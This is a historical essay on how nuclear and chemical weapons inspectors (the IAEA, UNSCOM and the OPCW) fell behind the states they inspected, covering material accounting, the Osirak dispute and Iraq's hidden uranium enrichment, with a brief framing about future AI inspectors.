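# Inspectors who fell behind: nuclear and chemical arms control, and the lessons for AI inspectors

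## What weapons inspectors are asked to find and how they fall behind

Arms inspectors check whether a state is keeping a promise about weapons, either never to build them or to give up the ones it has. The state knows more than the inspectors do, because its own engineers run the plants and its officials know where any secret sites are. Inspectors come from outside and see only what an agreement lets them see. Governments have relied heavily on inspectors to catch cheating despite this disadvantage, and the record is mixed. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq missed a secret uranium enrichment programme, although they were regularly visiting other nuclear buildings there.

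### Three inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, runs "safeguards", a system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. According to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022), inspectors in those states look for diversion, which means moving declared material from peaceful use to weapons or to an unknown purpose. They also look for undeclared production at declared plants, and for undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country.

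IAEA inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who must pass it to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board, not the inspectors, decides whether a breach has occurred, and if it finds one it must inform the UN Security Council. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022), counted only six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022. Referral can be political, as it was on 9 September 2026, when the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (The Express Tribune, 2026).

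The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had one country to inspect. *Security Council resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. It set up UNSCOM to inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose. The IAEA remained responsible for the nuclear work, with UNSCOM's help. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the staff of UNSCOM's successor, no international system of on-site inspection existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, so UNSCOM had to work out its procedures in the field. UNSCOM had very wide rights. In an exchange of letters in May 1991, Iraq agreed to inspections without notice, interviews, the copying of records and the export of samples. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, which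 could change its task or its rules.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the treaty body of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators in Geneva finished in 1992. The Convention bans the possession as well as the use of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors watch states destroy their stocks and old production plants, and they visit parts of the ordinary chemical industry that could serve a weapons programme. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a deliberate split between fact-finding and judgement. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, where the inspectors work, supplies the facts, and an Executive Council of member states considers what they mean for compliance. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, finds the treaty rather vague on who makes the final decision about whether a state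 has breached it. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member with doubts about another can ask the Council to clarify the matter. If it has no satisfactory answer within 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members. It can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the other state. The voting rule for these inspections favours the inspectors. The Council normally needs two thirds of its 41 members for substantive decisions, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of them, or 31, vote to stop it.

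In all of these bodies, the people who see the evidence are not the ones who judge it. A state can refuse to admit inspectors, and other states can decline to act on what the inspectors found. Inspectors' ignorance is therefore only one reason a cheat might escape, and it is a separate problem from governments' failure to use what inspectors already know.

### From declaration to report

All three inspectorates work in the same order. A state first submits a declaration, its formal account of the materials, sites and activities it must report. Inspectors visit the declared sites and compare what they find with the declaration. Laboratories and analysts then examine the samples and records, and the governing body receives a report.

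Procedures differ between inspection regimes. A state under the standard nuclear agreement must give the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. For routine inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. It draws a conclusion about each state every year. In 1991, Iraq had 15 days to produce its declarations, and UNSCOM sent samples to the national laboratories of friendly governments. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories, which must take part in proficiency tests to keep that status.

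Inspections begin with a declaration from the inspected state, which helps the inspectors, who are the weaker party. Without one, they would have to prove that a building belonged to a weapons programme, which can take deep technical knowledge. Once the state has committed itself to a list, they need only show that the list omits something reportable or contains a false entry, and the state then has to explain.

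### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration can fail by being incorrect, meaning that something in it is false, or by being incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something the state should have declared.

Suppose a city requires merchants to declare all the solvent they store. One merchant declares 400 drums in a warehouse on Dock Street. A fire inspector counts 400 drums there, opens some of them and finds solvent. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because the merchant also keeps 150 undeclared drums in a rented shed on Mill Lane. The inspector could count the Dock Street drums every day for a year without learning about the others. Evidence from elsewhere would help, such as a supplier's invoices for 550 drums, or a solvent stain on a lorry that the merchant says carries only furniture.

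Checking correctness is a limited task because the list tells inspectors where to go and what should be there. To check completeness, they have to establish that nothing undeclared exists anywhere in the country, and the best available result is that a serious search found no sign of it. The IAEA's most favourable verdict on a state, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities, therefore rests on finding "no indications" of diversion or undeclared work. According to the IAEA glossary, the agency offers governments credible but not absolute assurance.

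The people who drafted the standard nuclear agreement in the early 1970s understood the Mill Lane problem. South Africa's delegation proposed limiting safeguards to declared material and lost, because a state could then cheat by leaving material undeclared. Pursuit (2022), a University of Melbourne magazine, recounts this episode in an article linked to Trevor Findlay's book on the culture of the inspectorate. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, accordingly describes verifying both the correctness and the completeness of declarations as the IAEA's right and obligation. For about two decades, however, inspectors concentrated on correctness, even though they had a legal mandate to look for undeclared work.

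### Four causes of lag

Inspectors can fall behind the party they inspect because they lack know-how, authority, information or instruments. This division is this report's own, and no inspectorate uses it officially. It is useful because each shortage needs a different remedy.

Know-how is the ability to recognise what one is looking at. When UNSCOM opened in 1991, it had no more than a dozen officers and experts at headquarters, and the UN system had far too little of the expertise it needed in chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM recruited from national defence laboratories and from the advisers to the chemical weapons negotiations. Inspectors can catch up quickly in know-how if someone else has the knowledge and is willing to share it.

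Authority means the rights inspectors can use in practice, which may be fewer than the rights they hold on paper. On routine visits, IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. If routine inspections are not enough, the IAEA can request a special inspection, but over the years officials came to regard such requests as too sensitive to make. North Korea "simply said no" when the IAEA did request one, according to Pursuit.

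Inspectors with the legal right to enter a site still need information that gives them a reason to go there. Before Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, IAEA inspectors had to judge a state's compliance from its declarations and their own visits, and could not take press reports into account. Governments were also reluctant to share intelligence that might expose their sources.

Inspectors use instruments to detect or measure what people cannot see. UNSCOM needed satellite pictures, aerial surveillance and specialised laboratories, which only a few governments could supply. UNMOVIC records that two states shared imagery case by case. Borrowed instruments work, but inspectors can use them only when the owner agrees to lend them.

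The causes overlap, and fixing one may achieve little while another remains. Wide rights of entry are of limited use to inspectors who would not recognise a fermenter for growing anthrax, and a satellite picture of a suspicious building settles little if nobody may go inside. It is also easy to misdiagnose why inspectors fall behind, for example by blaming incompetence when the cause may be a rule against reading newspapers.

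### Two kinds of error

An inspector who has fallen behind the inspected party can miss a real weapons programme, or suspect one that no longer exists or never did. Statisticians at the IAEA treat the small-scale versions of these errors as probabilities. The non-detection probability, β, is the chance of finding nothing wrong when material is missing, and the false-alarm probability, α, is the chance of concluding that material is missing when all of it is there.

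For declared stock the arithmetic is straightforward. Say the merchant has secretly emptied 20 of the 400 drums on Dock Street. The IAEA estimates the number of items to check, n, from the total N, the number of falsified items D and the accepted chance of a miss:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

With N = 400, D = 20 and β = 0.1, the inspector needs to open 44 drums at random for a roughly 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one, provided that an empty drum is always recognisable. For an even chance, 14 drums are enough. An inspector who knows very little about the solvent trade can therefore still put the merchant at serious risk of exposure, because the merchant cannot tell which drums the inspector will open.

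Inspectors cannot do anything comparable for Mill Lane. They have no list to sample from, and do not know N or D or even that the shed exists. At declared sites, they can choose the probability of non-detection and do enough inspection to achieve it, but they have to use judgment to estimate the chance of missing an undeclared programme. A low probability for the declared sites gives no information about the rest of the country.

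Each false alarm uses up inspectors' time and some of the goodwill on which access depends, so the IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm, α, low, at around 1 per cent. But with the same measurements, a stricter standard for raising the alarm means that inspectors miss more real losses. To reduce both errors, inspectors need more measurements or better ones.

False suspicion is more dangerous when it concerns a whole programme, and a state can bring it on itself. If the merchant panics and pours the 150 drums from Mill Lane into the river at night, the invoices will still show 550 drums but the inspector will find only 400. The merchant, now telling the truth, will say there are no others but won't be able to prove it. Iraq similarly destroyed some of its weapons, especially missiles, without declaring it, and overhead imagery helped inspectors notice. Weapons destroyed in secret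 leave the same gap in the records as hidden weapons. An inspector who has been deceived before will tend to assume the weapons are hidden, as many governments did about Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

### Why the history bears on AI

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would give part of the checking to an AI inspector, an AI system that checks, on behalf of the parties, what other AI systems or their developers do. The inspector may be weaker than the frontier systems it inspects, meaning the most capable in existence at the time, if only because better systems would appear while the parties tested it at length before trusting it. It would then be in a similar position to UNSCOM's small staff in 1991. UNSCOM, however, could borrow chemists and missile engineers who were as skilled as Iraq's. If an AI inspector lacks expertise, there may be no other system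 equal to the inspected one that could help it, so it would depend even more on its authority, information and instruments.

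## Counting declared nuclear material, 1957–1981

The IAEA's founders wanted it mainly to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and they made inspection a condition of its help. The 1957 Statute, reproduced in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), required safeguards to ensure that materials, equipment and information supplied through the agency did not further "any military purpose". According to Sokolski's *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that no procedure could prevent every diversion, and that the agency would probably detect one only some time afterwards. As much as 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production might go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

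According to a later IAEA description, a state that signed one of the early agreements accepted safeguards only on specified facilities or materials. It could import one reactor under safeguards and build another without them. India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974, had both safeguarded and unsafeguarded plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap in 1970 for its members without nuclear weapons.

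### The model agreement

The IAEA negotiates a safeguards agreement with each of these states from a single model, the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The model gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". Source material is mostly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mostly plutonium and enriched uranium.

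The negotiators paired this broad commitment with protections for the inspected state. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, and must avoid hampering the nuclear industry or exposing its commercial secrets. Reactor operators get the longer notice period, a week. The notice includes the inspectors' names and the buildings they will visit. Even for unannounced visits, the IAEA should tell the state, where practicable, roughly when to expect inspectors.

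On routine visits, inspectors have access to the plant's records and to strategic points, which are typically places where they can measure material or watch it pass. The Director General proposes each inspector by name to the state, which has 30 days to accept or refuse and can later object to someone it has accepted. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

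INFCIRC/153 also caps the amount of inspection. For a reactor holding more than a small quantity of material, the maximum is one sixth of a "man-year" per year, or 50 days' work by one inspector. The document excludes mines and ore-processing plants, and its full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Yellowcake, the concentrate that mills produce from ore, is not that pure, so a state has to report importing or exporting it but need not account for what happens to it inside the country.

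The IAEA can go beyond these limits with special inspections, but it has to consult the state first and get its agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand immediate action if it finds the matter urgent.

### How much and how soon

According to INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and at deterring states from diversion through the risk of early detection. The document does not define "timely" or "significant". An advisory group of technical experts proposed figures for both in 1977. According to Cochran, the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

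A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These were conventional estimates at the time. Fasick (1976), an official of the US General Accounting Office, gave the Senate ranges of 5 to 10 kg of plutonium and 20 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, think the IAEA's figures are about eight times too high. They estimate that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium, and that even a beginner would need only 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb.

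To decide what counts as timely, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested the rest of the weapon. The inspectors then have a target for how soon after a diversion they should detect it. Cochran gives these values:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detection |
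|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top row, the state could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. Cochran considers the 7 to 10 days realistic because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks that even prompt detection would leave too little time for the IAEA to report and governments to apply pressure. Fasick had warned in 1976 that a country might complete its weapon before any sanctions arrived. The targets can still help deter a government that fears being found out at all, but they cannot guarantee that anyone will stop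 one that goes ahead. The IAEA often missed the targets because it had too few resources and member states resisted more frequent visits.

### The material balance

Inspectors check declared material mainly by accounting, with cameras and seals in support. They divide a plant into areas and draw up a material balance for each one over a fixed period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

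An imaginary plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with 118 kg. The balance is 120 + 1,000 − 990 − 118, which leaves 12 kg unaccounted for. That is one and a half significant quantities, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone has taken the plutonium.

A plant's nuclear material accounts rarely balance to zero, even when nobody has diverted anything. Some plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and much of it is dissolved in liquids whose volume and concentration nobody can measure exactly. Random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, but weighing things more often on a scale that always reads slightly low does not reduce that systematic error.

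Suppose these errors together give the plant's annual balance a standard error of 1 per cent of the 1,000 kg it handles, or 10 kg. Even with nothing missing, the result would be more than 10 kg away from zero about one year in three, so the inspectors need a threshold below which they will not raise the alarm. If they accept false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the rate Sokolski quotes from the IAEA's glossary, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 16.5 kg, which is more than the missing 12 kg.

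A state that removes plutonium raises the expected result by the amount it removes. For the inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm, that amount must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 10 kg ≈ 33 kg

This is about four significant quantities. If the state took only one (8 kg), the inspectors would have about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the loss from the balance. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the smallest loss they could reliably detect to about 40 kg.

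More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect, but they can still miss gradual ones. In a month the plant handles about 83 kg, so a 1 per cent error is 0.8 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect the loss of 2.7 kg in a single month. This ignores errors in measuring the stock itself, which do not shrink when the period is shorter. A state could instead take 2 kg a month, or 24 kg over the year. If each month's errors were independent, they would partly cancel, the uncertainty for the year would fall to about 3 kg, and the inspectors would probably notice the loss. But if the same faulty instrument distorted every month's result in the same direction, the uncertainty would still be 10 kg and they might well miss it.

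The figures for real plants are similar. Cochran puts the typical discrepancy at plants of this kind at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what they process. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used power-reactor fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, this means 4 to 8 kg of plutonium a year. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran concludes that a state could take a significant quantity from one in about a month without detection. This argument is rough, since it assumes a state could hide a theft as large as the whole discrepancy and leaves out cameras and seals. But accounting does have a real limit, because inspectors at a large plant could have every legal right they wanted and still lack instruments accurate enough to tell a theft from a measurement error.

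The problem is much smaller at reactors, where the material comes in solid fuel elements that inspectors can count. Most declared sites in the 1970s were of this simpler kind, which may have made the system look more reliable than it was. Fasick considered the real effectiveness of safeguards "not known", even though the IAEA had never announced a diversion. American and IAEA officials generally conceded to his office that a country could get around safeguards if it accepted the expense and the risk of detection.

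### From "all" to "declared"

Accounting for declared material cannot reveal an undeclared plant. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) traces how inspectors came to believe that undeclared material was not their responsibility, although INFCIRC/153 covers "all" nuclear material.

This was partly the result of a choice governments made at the start. Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, recalled that the 1970 negotiations over the model agreement produced "a sort of dogma for field work—if not a taboo". The delegates considered whether inspections should also be able to detect undeclared facilities but decided, as he remembered it, that looking for clandestine activities "was out of the question". The department designed its inspections accordingly.

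This is one man's recollection, but it is consistent with the text of the agreement, which has detailed rules for measuring declared material and none for finding undeclared plants. A state is unlikely to agree to a strategic point inside a plant it is hiding. The IAEA's obligation therefore covered the whole country, but its routine powers applied to only a few places in it. Inspectors could look elsewhere only through a special inspection, and the staff assumed that states would object to one.

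Many later recruits did not know that limiting safeguards to declared material had been a choice. Roger Howsley, then at British Nuclear Fuels, once told his director that he could not see the reason for the limit, since nobody would divert declared material. The director tapped him on the head and said he would understand eventually. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised that even colleagues in its legal office assumed safeguards concerned only declared material. Outsiders made the same assumption. Fasick told the Senate in 1976 that the agency had no authority to seek out undeclared facilities, although the model agreement was then only four years old.

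Findlay gives several reasons why the habit lasted. The word "diversion" came from older American agreements meant to stop countries misusing material the United States had supplied. It suggests moving something from its declared place, so it poorly describes uranium that a state has mined and enriched in secret. Many inspectors were engineers, more comfortable measuring things than speculating about what a government might be hiding. Member states had in effect nominated them, without rigorous selection or any test of investigative skill, and they had little early training. Each year they had more declared plants to visit on a tight budget, and no major violation had come to light to suggest that they were looking in the wrong place.

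In 1993 Rich Hooper, who helped design the model agreement, spent a couple of weeks looking for the cause with David Fischer, a veteran of the agency. Hooper concluded that there was no answer and "it just is that way". This is hard to reconcile with Rometsch's clear memory of a decision. Most likely, governments did rule out searches in 1970 without writing the ban into the agreement, and the people who inherited the practice no longer knew why it existed.

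The inspectors therefore fell behind at first because they lacked authority, although some of the authority they lacked in practice had always existed on paper. This then left them without the necessary skills, because an agency that does not search has no reason to hire or train investigators. When the IAEA later sought wider rights under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement of 1997, it had to change its staff's habits as well as its rules.

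### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq called Tamuz-1. The French-built research reactor, near Baghdad, was close to starting up. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors had found nothing wrong. Israel's government argued that safeguards could not reliably stop Iraq from secretly acquiring a bomb.

Roger Richter agreed. He was the only American in the IAEA section responsible for inspecting Iraq, though he had never inspected there himself. He resigned on 16 June and testified three days later to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in hearings published as *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). He asked the senators to imagine they were inspectors preparing to visit the reactor.

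Inspectors would have to be acceptable to Iraq. Since 1976, Richter said, every inspector there had been Soviet or Hungarian. They would give several weeks' notice and apply for a visa, and Iraq might ask them to come at a more convenient time. At the reactor they would count the fuel elements, use a meter to check that any fresh ones contained enriched uranium, and look for the blue glow that used fuel gives off under water. They would then go home and report that everything matched. Richter said the hardest part of the job was ignoring the signs of what might be going on next door.

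Richter worried that Iraq could use the reactor to make plutonium. The reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, but neutrons from its core could turn ordinary uranium placed nearby into plutonium. Iraq had bought about 100 tons of yellowcake, which was exempt from the accounting rules. It could convert this into metal or oxide, put it around the core, and remove it within days when an inspection was due. It could then separate the plutonium in nearby Italian-supplied laboratories, which inspectors could not enter as long as Iraq declared no nuclear material there. The accounts would show nothing missing, because the uranium had never been recorded in them.

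Richter estimated that Iraq could make 17 to 24 kg of plutonium a year this way. Inspections were about four months apart, so at the higher rate Iraq could make 8 kg between visits, enough for a bomb. The reactor had no surveillance cameras. Richter wanted some, though he admitted that the pictures would be ambiguous, since the staff of a research reactor are always putting samples in and taking them out. A year earlier, he had warned the US mission in Vienna that safeguards were "totally incapable" of detecting plutonium production at large reactors of this type.

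Hans Gruemm, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, published the agency's case later that year in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He considered two ways Iraq might have cheated. The first was to steal the reactor's fuel. But Iraq had only about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium there, less than half a significant quantity, so two or three inspections a year were enough for the time being. Once more than one significant quantity of fresh fuel had arrived, the IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks. It also expected to install tamper-proof automatic cameras, and to inspect less often once the fuel had become highly radioactive.

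IAEA staff had considered the second way, Richter's, since the end of 1979, when they learned of shipments of natural and depleted uranium to Iraq and calculated how much plutonium the reactor could make. They found that Iraq would have to remove the reflectors around the core, insert 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel, and surround the core with more. This would yield at most 8 to 16 kg of plutonium a year, or one to two significant quantities, and would use up several cores' worth of fuel annually. France supplied the fuel and had promised to notify the IAEA of shipments in advance, so Gruemm expected France to stop supplying Iraq. Inspectors looking down into the pool would easily see the changes to the core, and cameras would cover the time between visits. He concluded that the IAEA "would certainly have" detected the plutonium production.

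Gruemm was right about the fuel, which Richter had left out of his prepared testimony. Herbert Kouts, a nuclear scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory who testified alongside Richter, estimated that Iraq would need 100 to 200 kg of enriched uranium a year to sustain such an operation. Iraq could not make this uranium itself or import it unnoticed. Kouts also thought that the added uranium might give off as much as a tenth of the core's heat, and that inspectors would probably spot the extra equipment needed to cool it.

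The planned inspection schedule would also have made Richter's trick much harder. At Gruemm's higher rate of 16 kg a year, Iraq would need six months to make enough plutonium for one bomb. If inspectors came every two weeks, Iraq would have to remove the uranium and put it back about 13 times in those six months, losing production each time. Richter was also wrong that Iraq's agreement limited the IAEA to three visits a year. US officials pointed out that the agreement allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year for each of the two French reactors, some of them unannounced, in written comments that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed.

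However, Richter was describing existing inspections, while Gruemm was mostly describing ones the IAEA intended to carry out. The US officials, who had checked their comments with the IAEA, agreed with Richter that counting fuel would not be enough once the reactor was running. The agency was still working out what other measures to use and had not yet written them into the detailed arrangements for the reactor. Iraq had indicated that it would accept any measures that did not single it out, but this condition left room for argument.

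Inspection plans had already slipped. An air raid in September 1980 did the reactor little damage, but Iraq restricted access afterwards. The second inspection took place in January 1981, nearly seven months after the first, at night and partly by flashlight because of the wartime blackout. If the reactor had been running at Gruemm's top rate, Iraq could have made about 9 kg of plutonium between the two inspections. His "certainly" was too strong, and nobody could test it after the later bombing.

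Richter was also right about the yellowcake and the Italian laboratories. Gruemm answered that the laboratories would have come under safeguards as soon as they contained nuclear material. That was the law, but it relied on Iraq to declare the material, which a cheating state would not do. His better argument was that the laboratories were useless without plutonium, and that Iraq could get plutonium only from the reactor. The yellowcake purchase was suspicious. When the committee's chairman asked why Iraq would want so much yellowcake, Kouts could not think of a reason. The IAEA knew about the purchase because Portugal had reported it, but its inspectors had no right to ask where the material had gone. Iraq invited them to see it in November 1981.

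Kouts gave the senators a mixed answer on whether safeguards would have caught Iraq. He said the accounting alone would have failed against a clever enough state, but the rules had revealed a great deal about what Iraq was building and buying, and governments could draw their own conclusions. Gruemm likewise acknowledged that detection was only part of deterrence, and that much depended on what the Security Council would do afterwards. He quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who thought safeguards reasonable while states respected them but noted that a state could leave the treaty at three months' notice.

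Richter and Gruemm were arguing about a reactor that Iraq had declared, with foreign engineers on site and fuel that only France would supply. The secret laboratories Richter described mattered only because they stood beside it. The US officials thought it unreasonable for inspectors to "roam across a country" looking for anything else. Kouts came closest to the larger danger when the chairman asked whether a state that wanted a bomb would choose a reactor like Osirak. He said that if he were doing it in secret, he would instead build something that ran on natural uranium and never reveal it. Iraq later hid a different kind of project, electromagnetic uranium enrichment, which needed no reactor.

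## The Iraqi enrichment programme that inspections missed, 1981–1991

Richter and Gruemm's estimates of how much plutonium Osirak might produce ranged from 8 to 24 kg a year. In 1979, Iraq's own scientists had put the maximum at 2 kg, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) by Albright, a physicist who took part in the later inspections. The Israeli raid closed the plutonium route in any case. Iraq tried to buy a replacement reactor but could not, and in late 1981 it set up a secret office to enrich uranium.

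Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the British-educated physicist who headed the office, later told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it. He had an interest in blaming Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before the raid. But the timing of the decision fits his account.

### Sorting uranium with magnets

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs in concentrated form. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods rely on the small difference in their mass.

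Electromagnetic isotope separation gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and sends the beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends their paths into arcs. Uranium-238 is heavier and harder to turn than uranium-235, so it follows a slightly wider arc and lands in a separate container. For atoms of equal energy, the radius of the arc grows with the square root of the mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6 per cent (√(238/235) ≈ 1.006). The method is also slow, because a beam carries very little material and operators have to stop each machine to take the uranium out. The beam also tends to spread, which blurs the separation.

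The United States used this method in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, with machines called calutrons. They produced the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, though engineers had serious trouble scaling them up. The United States gave up the method once gaseous diffusion worked as an alternative, and it declassified much of the technology after the war. By the 1980s the most efficient method in use was the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed. Calutrons needed a lot of electricity, labour and uranium to produce a small amount of enriched uranium, and most experts assumed that no government would choose them again.

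Iraq had different priorities. Jay Davis and David Kay point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it had cheap hydroelectric power standing idle for much of the time. Davis, an accelerator physicist at an American weapons laboratory, and Kay, who led three of the IAEA's teams, interviewed the Iraqi engineers at length. The engineers had been confident in 1982 that they already had the necessary skills. The science was in the open literature, and export controls did not cover the equipment. Iraq also worked on four other methods, including centrifuges. It had judged centrifuges too difficult in 1981, but German experts gave it extensive help with them from 1988.

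### The size of the programme

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's whole nuclear weapons effort cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Albright puts the enrichment work alone at more than $1 billion. The early figures may be too high. Davis and Kay estimate that the main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris north of Baghdad, cost $2–3 billion. An Iraqi document that inspectors seized in 1991 allots about $165 million to the plant's buildings and power supply. The separators would have cost extra, but the gap is large.

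The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, 8 were running and Iraq was assembling another 17. Iraq was also building a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of Baghdad, partly so that one might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. Davis and Kay calculated that Tarmiya, complete and working as designed, would have produced 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. They did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 separators to work that well.

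Albright later reviewed the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized, which show that the machines performed poorly. In their best month, November 1990, the eight separators at Tarmiya produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what they should have produced. The whole electromagnetic programme, including experimental machines elsewhere, made about 1.3 kg of slightly enriched uranium. At the declared enrichment levels, this contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, or 0.3 per cent of a significant quantity.

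Some inspectors overestimated Iraq's experimental separators because they misunderstood the word "availability". Iraq told them in 1991 that the machines had reached an availability of 35 per cent, which they took to be the share of the time that the machines worked at full output. The Iraqis meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected, and they did not count the time between runs. Albright estimated that the figure for 1990 was about 15 per cent by the inspectors' definition.

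Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb vary. The summary of Davis and Kay's article puts Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Albright thinks it highly unlikely that Tarmiya could have produced 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium before mid-1993, and expects it would have taken a year or two longer. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), estimates of how long Iraq still needed to build a weapon ranged from months to three or four years, because inspectors lacked documents and Iraqi answers were inconsistent.

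### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what they examined: a Soviet-built research reactor, a small French one, a fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. Leslie Thorne, a former senior IAEA safeguards official who led one of the 1991 teams, writes that these facilities "clearly represented only a part of the total activity".

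Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraq built and tested several generations of electromagnetic separators. It first separated uranium there in January 1986, and from the spring of 1988 larger machines in Building 80 enriched it regularly. Other laboratories worked on centrifuge, chemical and laser enrichment. For more than two years, inspectors came to count reactor fuel on a site where Iraq was secretly enriching uranium.

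Iraq also separated a little plutonium at Tuwaitha, in a laboratory equipped by an Italian company. In 1988 it processed a used fuel element that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards, and obtained 2.26 grams. It then made its own fuel from natural uranium, irradiated it secretly in the Soviet-built reactor and extracted another 2.7 grams, in breach of its safeguards agreement. Davis and Kay round each amount up to 3 grams.

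This was Richter's scenario on a small scale. Unrecorded uranium went into a declared reactor and then to an Italian-equipped laboratory next door. Gruemm had argued that inspectors would see the changes needed to make kilograms, and this case does not refute him, because Iraq could make five grams, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, without visibly rebuilding anything. But Iraq did not declare the material it took to the laboratory, so the safeguards Gruemm had counted on there never applied.

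### The 1990 crash plan

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. In mid-August its leaders ordered engineers to extract the highly enriched uranium from the country's safeguarded reactor fuel and use it in a weapon. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, gave them six months.

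The French and Soviet fuel had originally contained 39.5 kg of uranium enriched to an average of about 84 per cent, or about 33 kg of uranium-235. This was one and a third significant quantities. Only about a third of it was in fresh fuel, well below one significant quantity, and the IAEA had long treated small stocks of fresh fuel as a reason to visit infrequently. Iraq intended to combine the fresh and used fuel.

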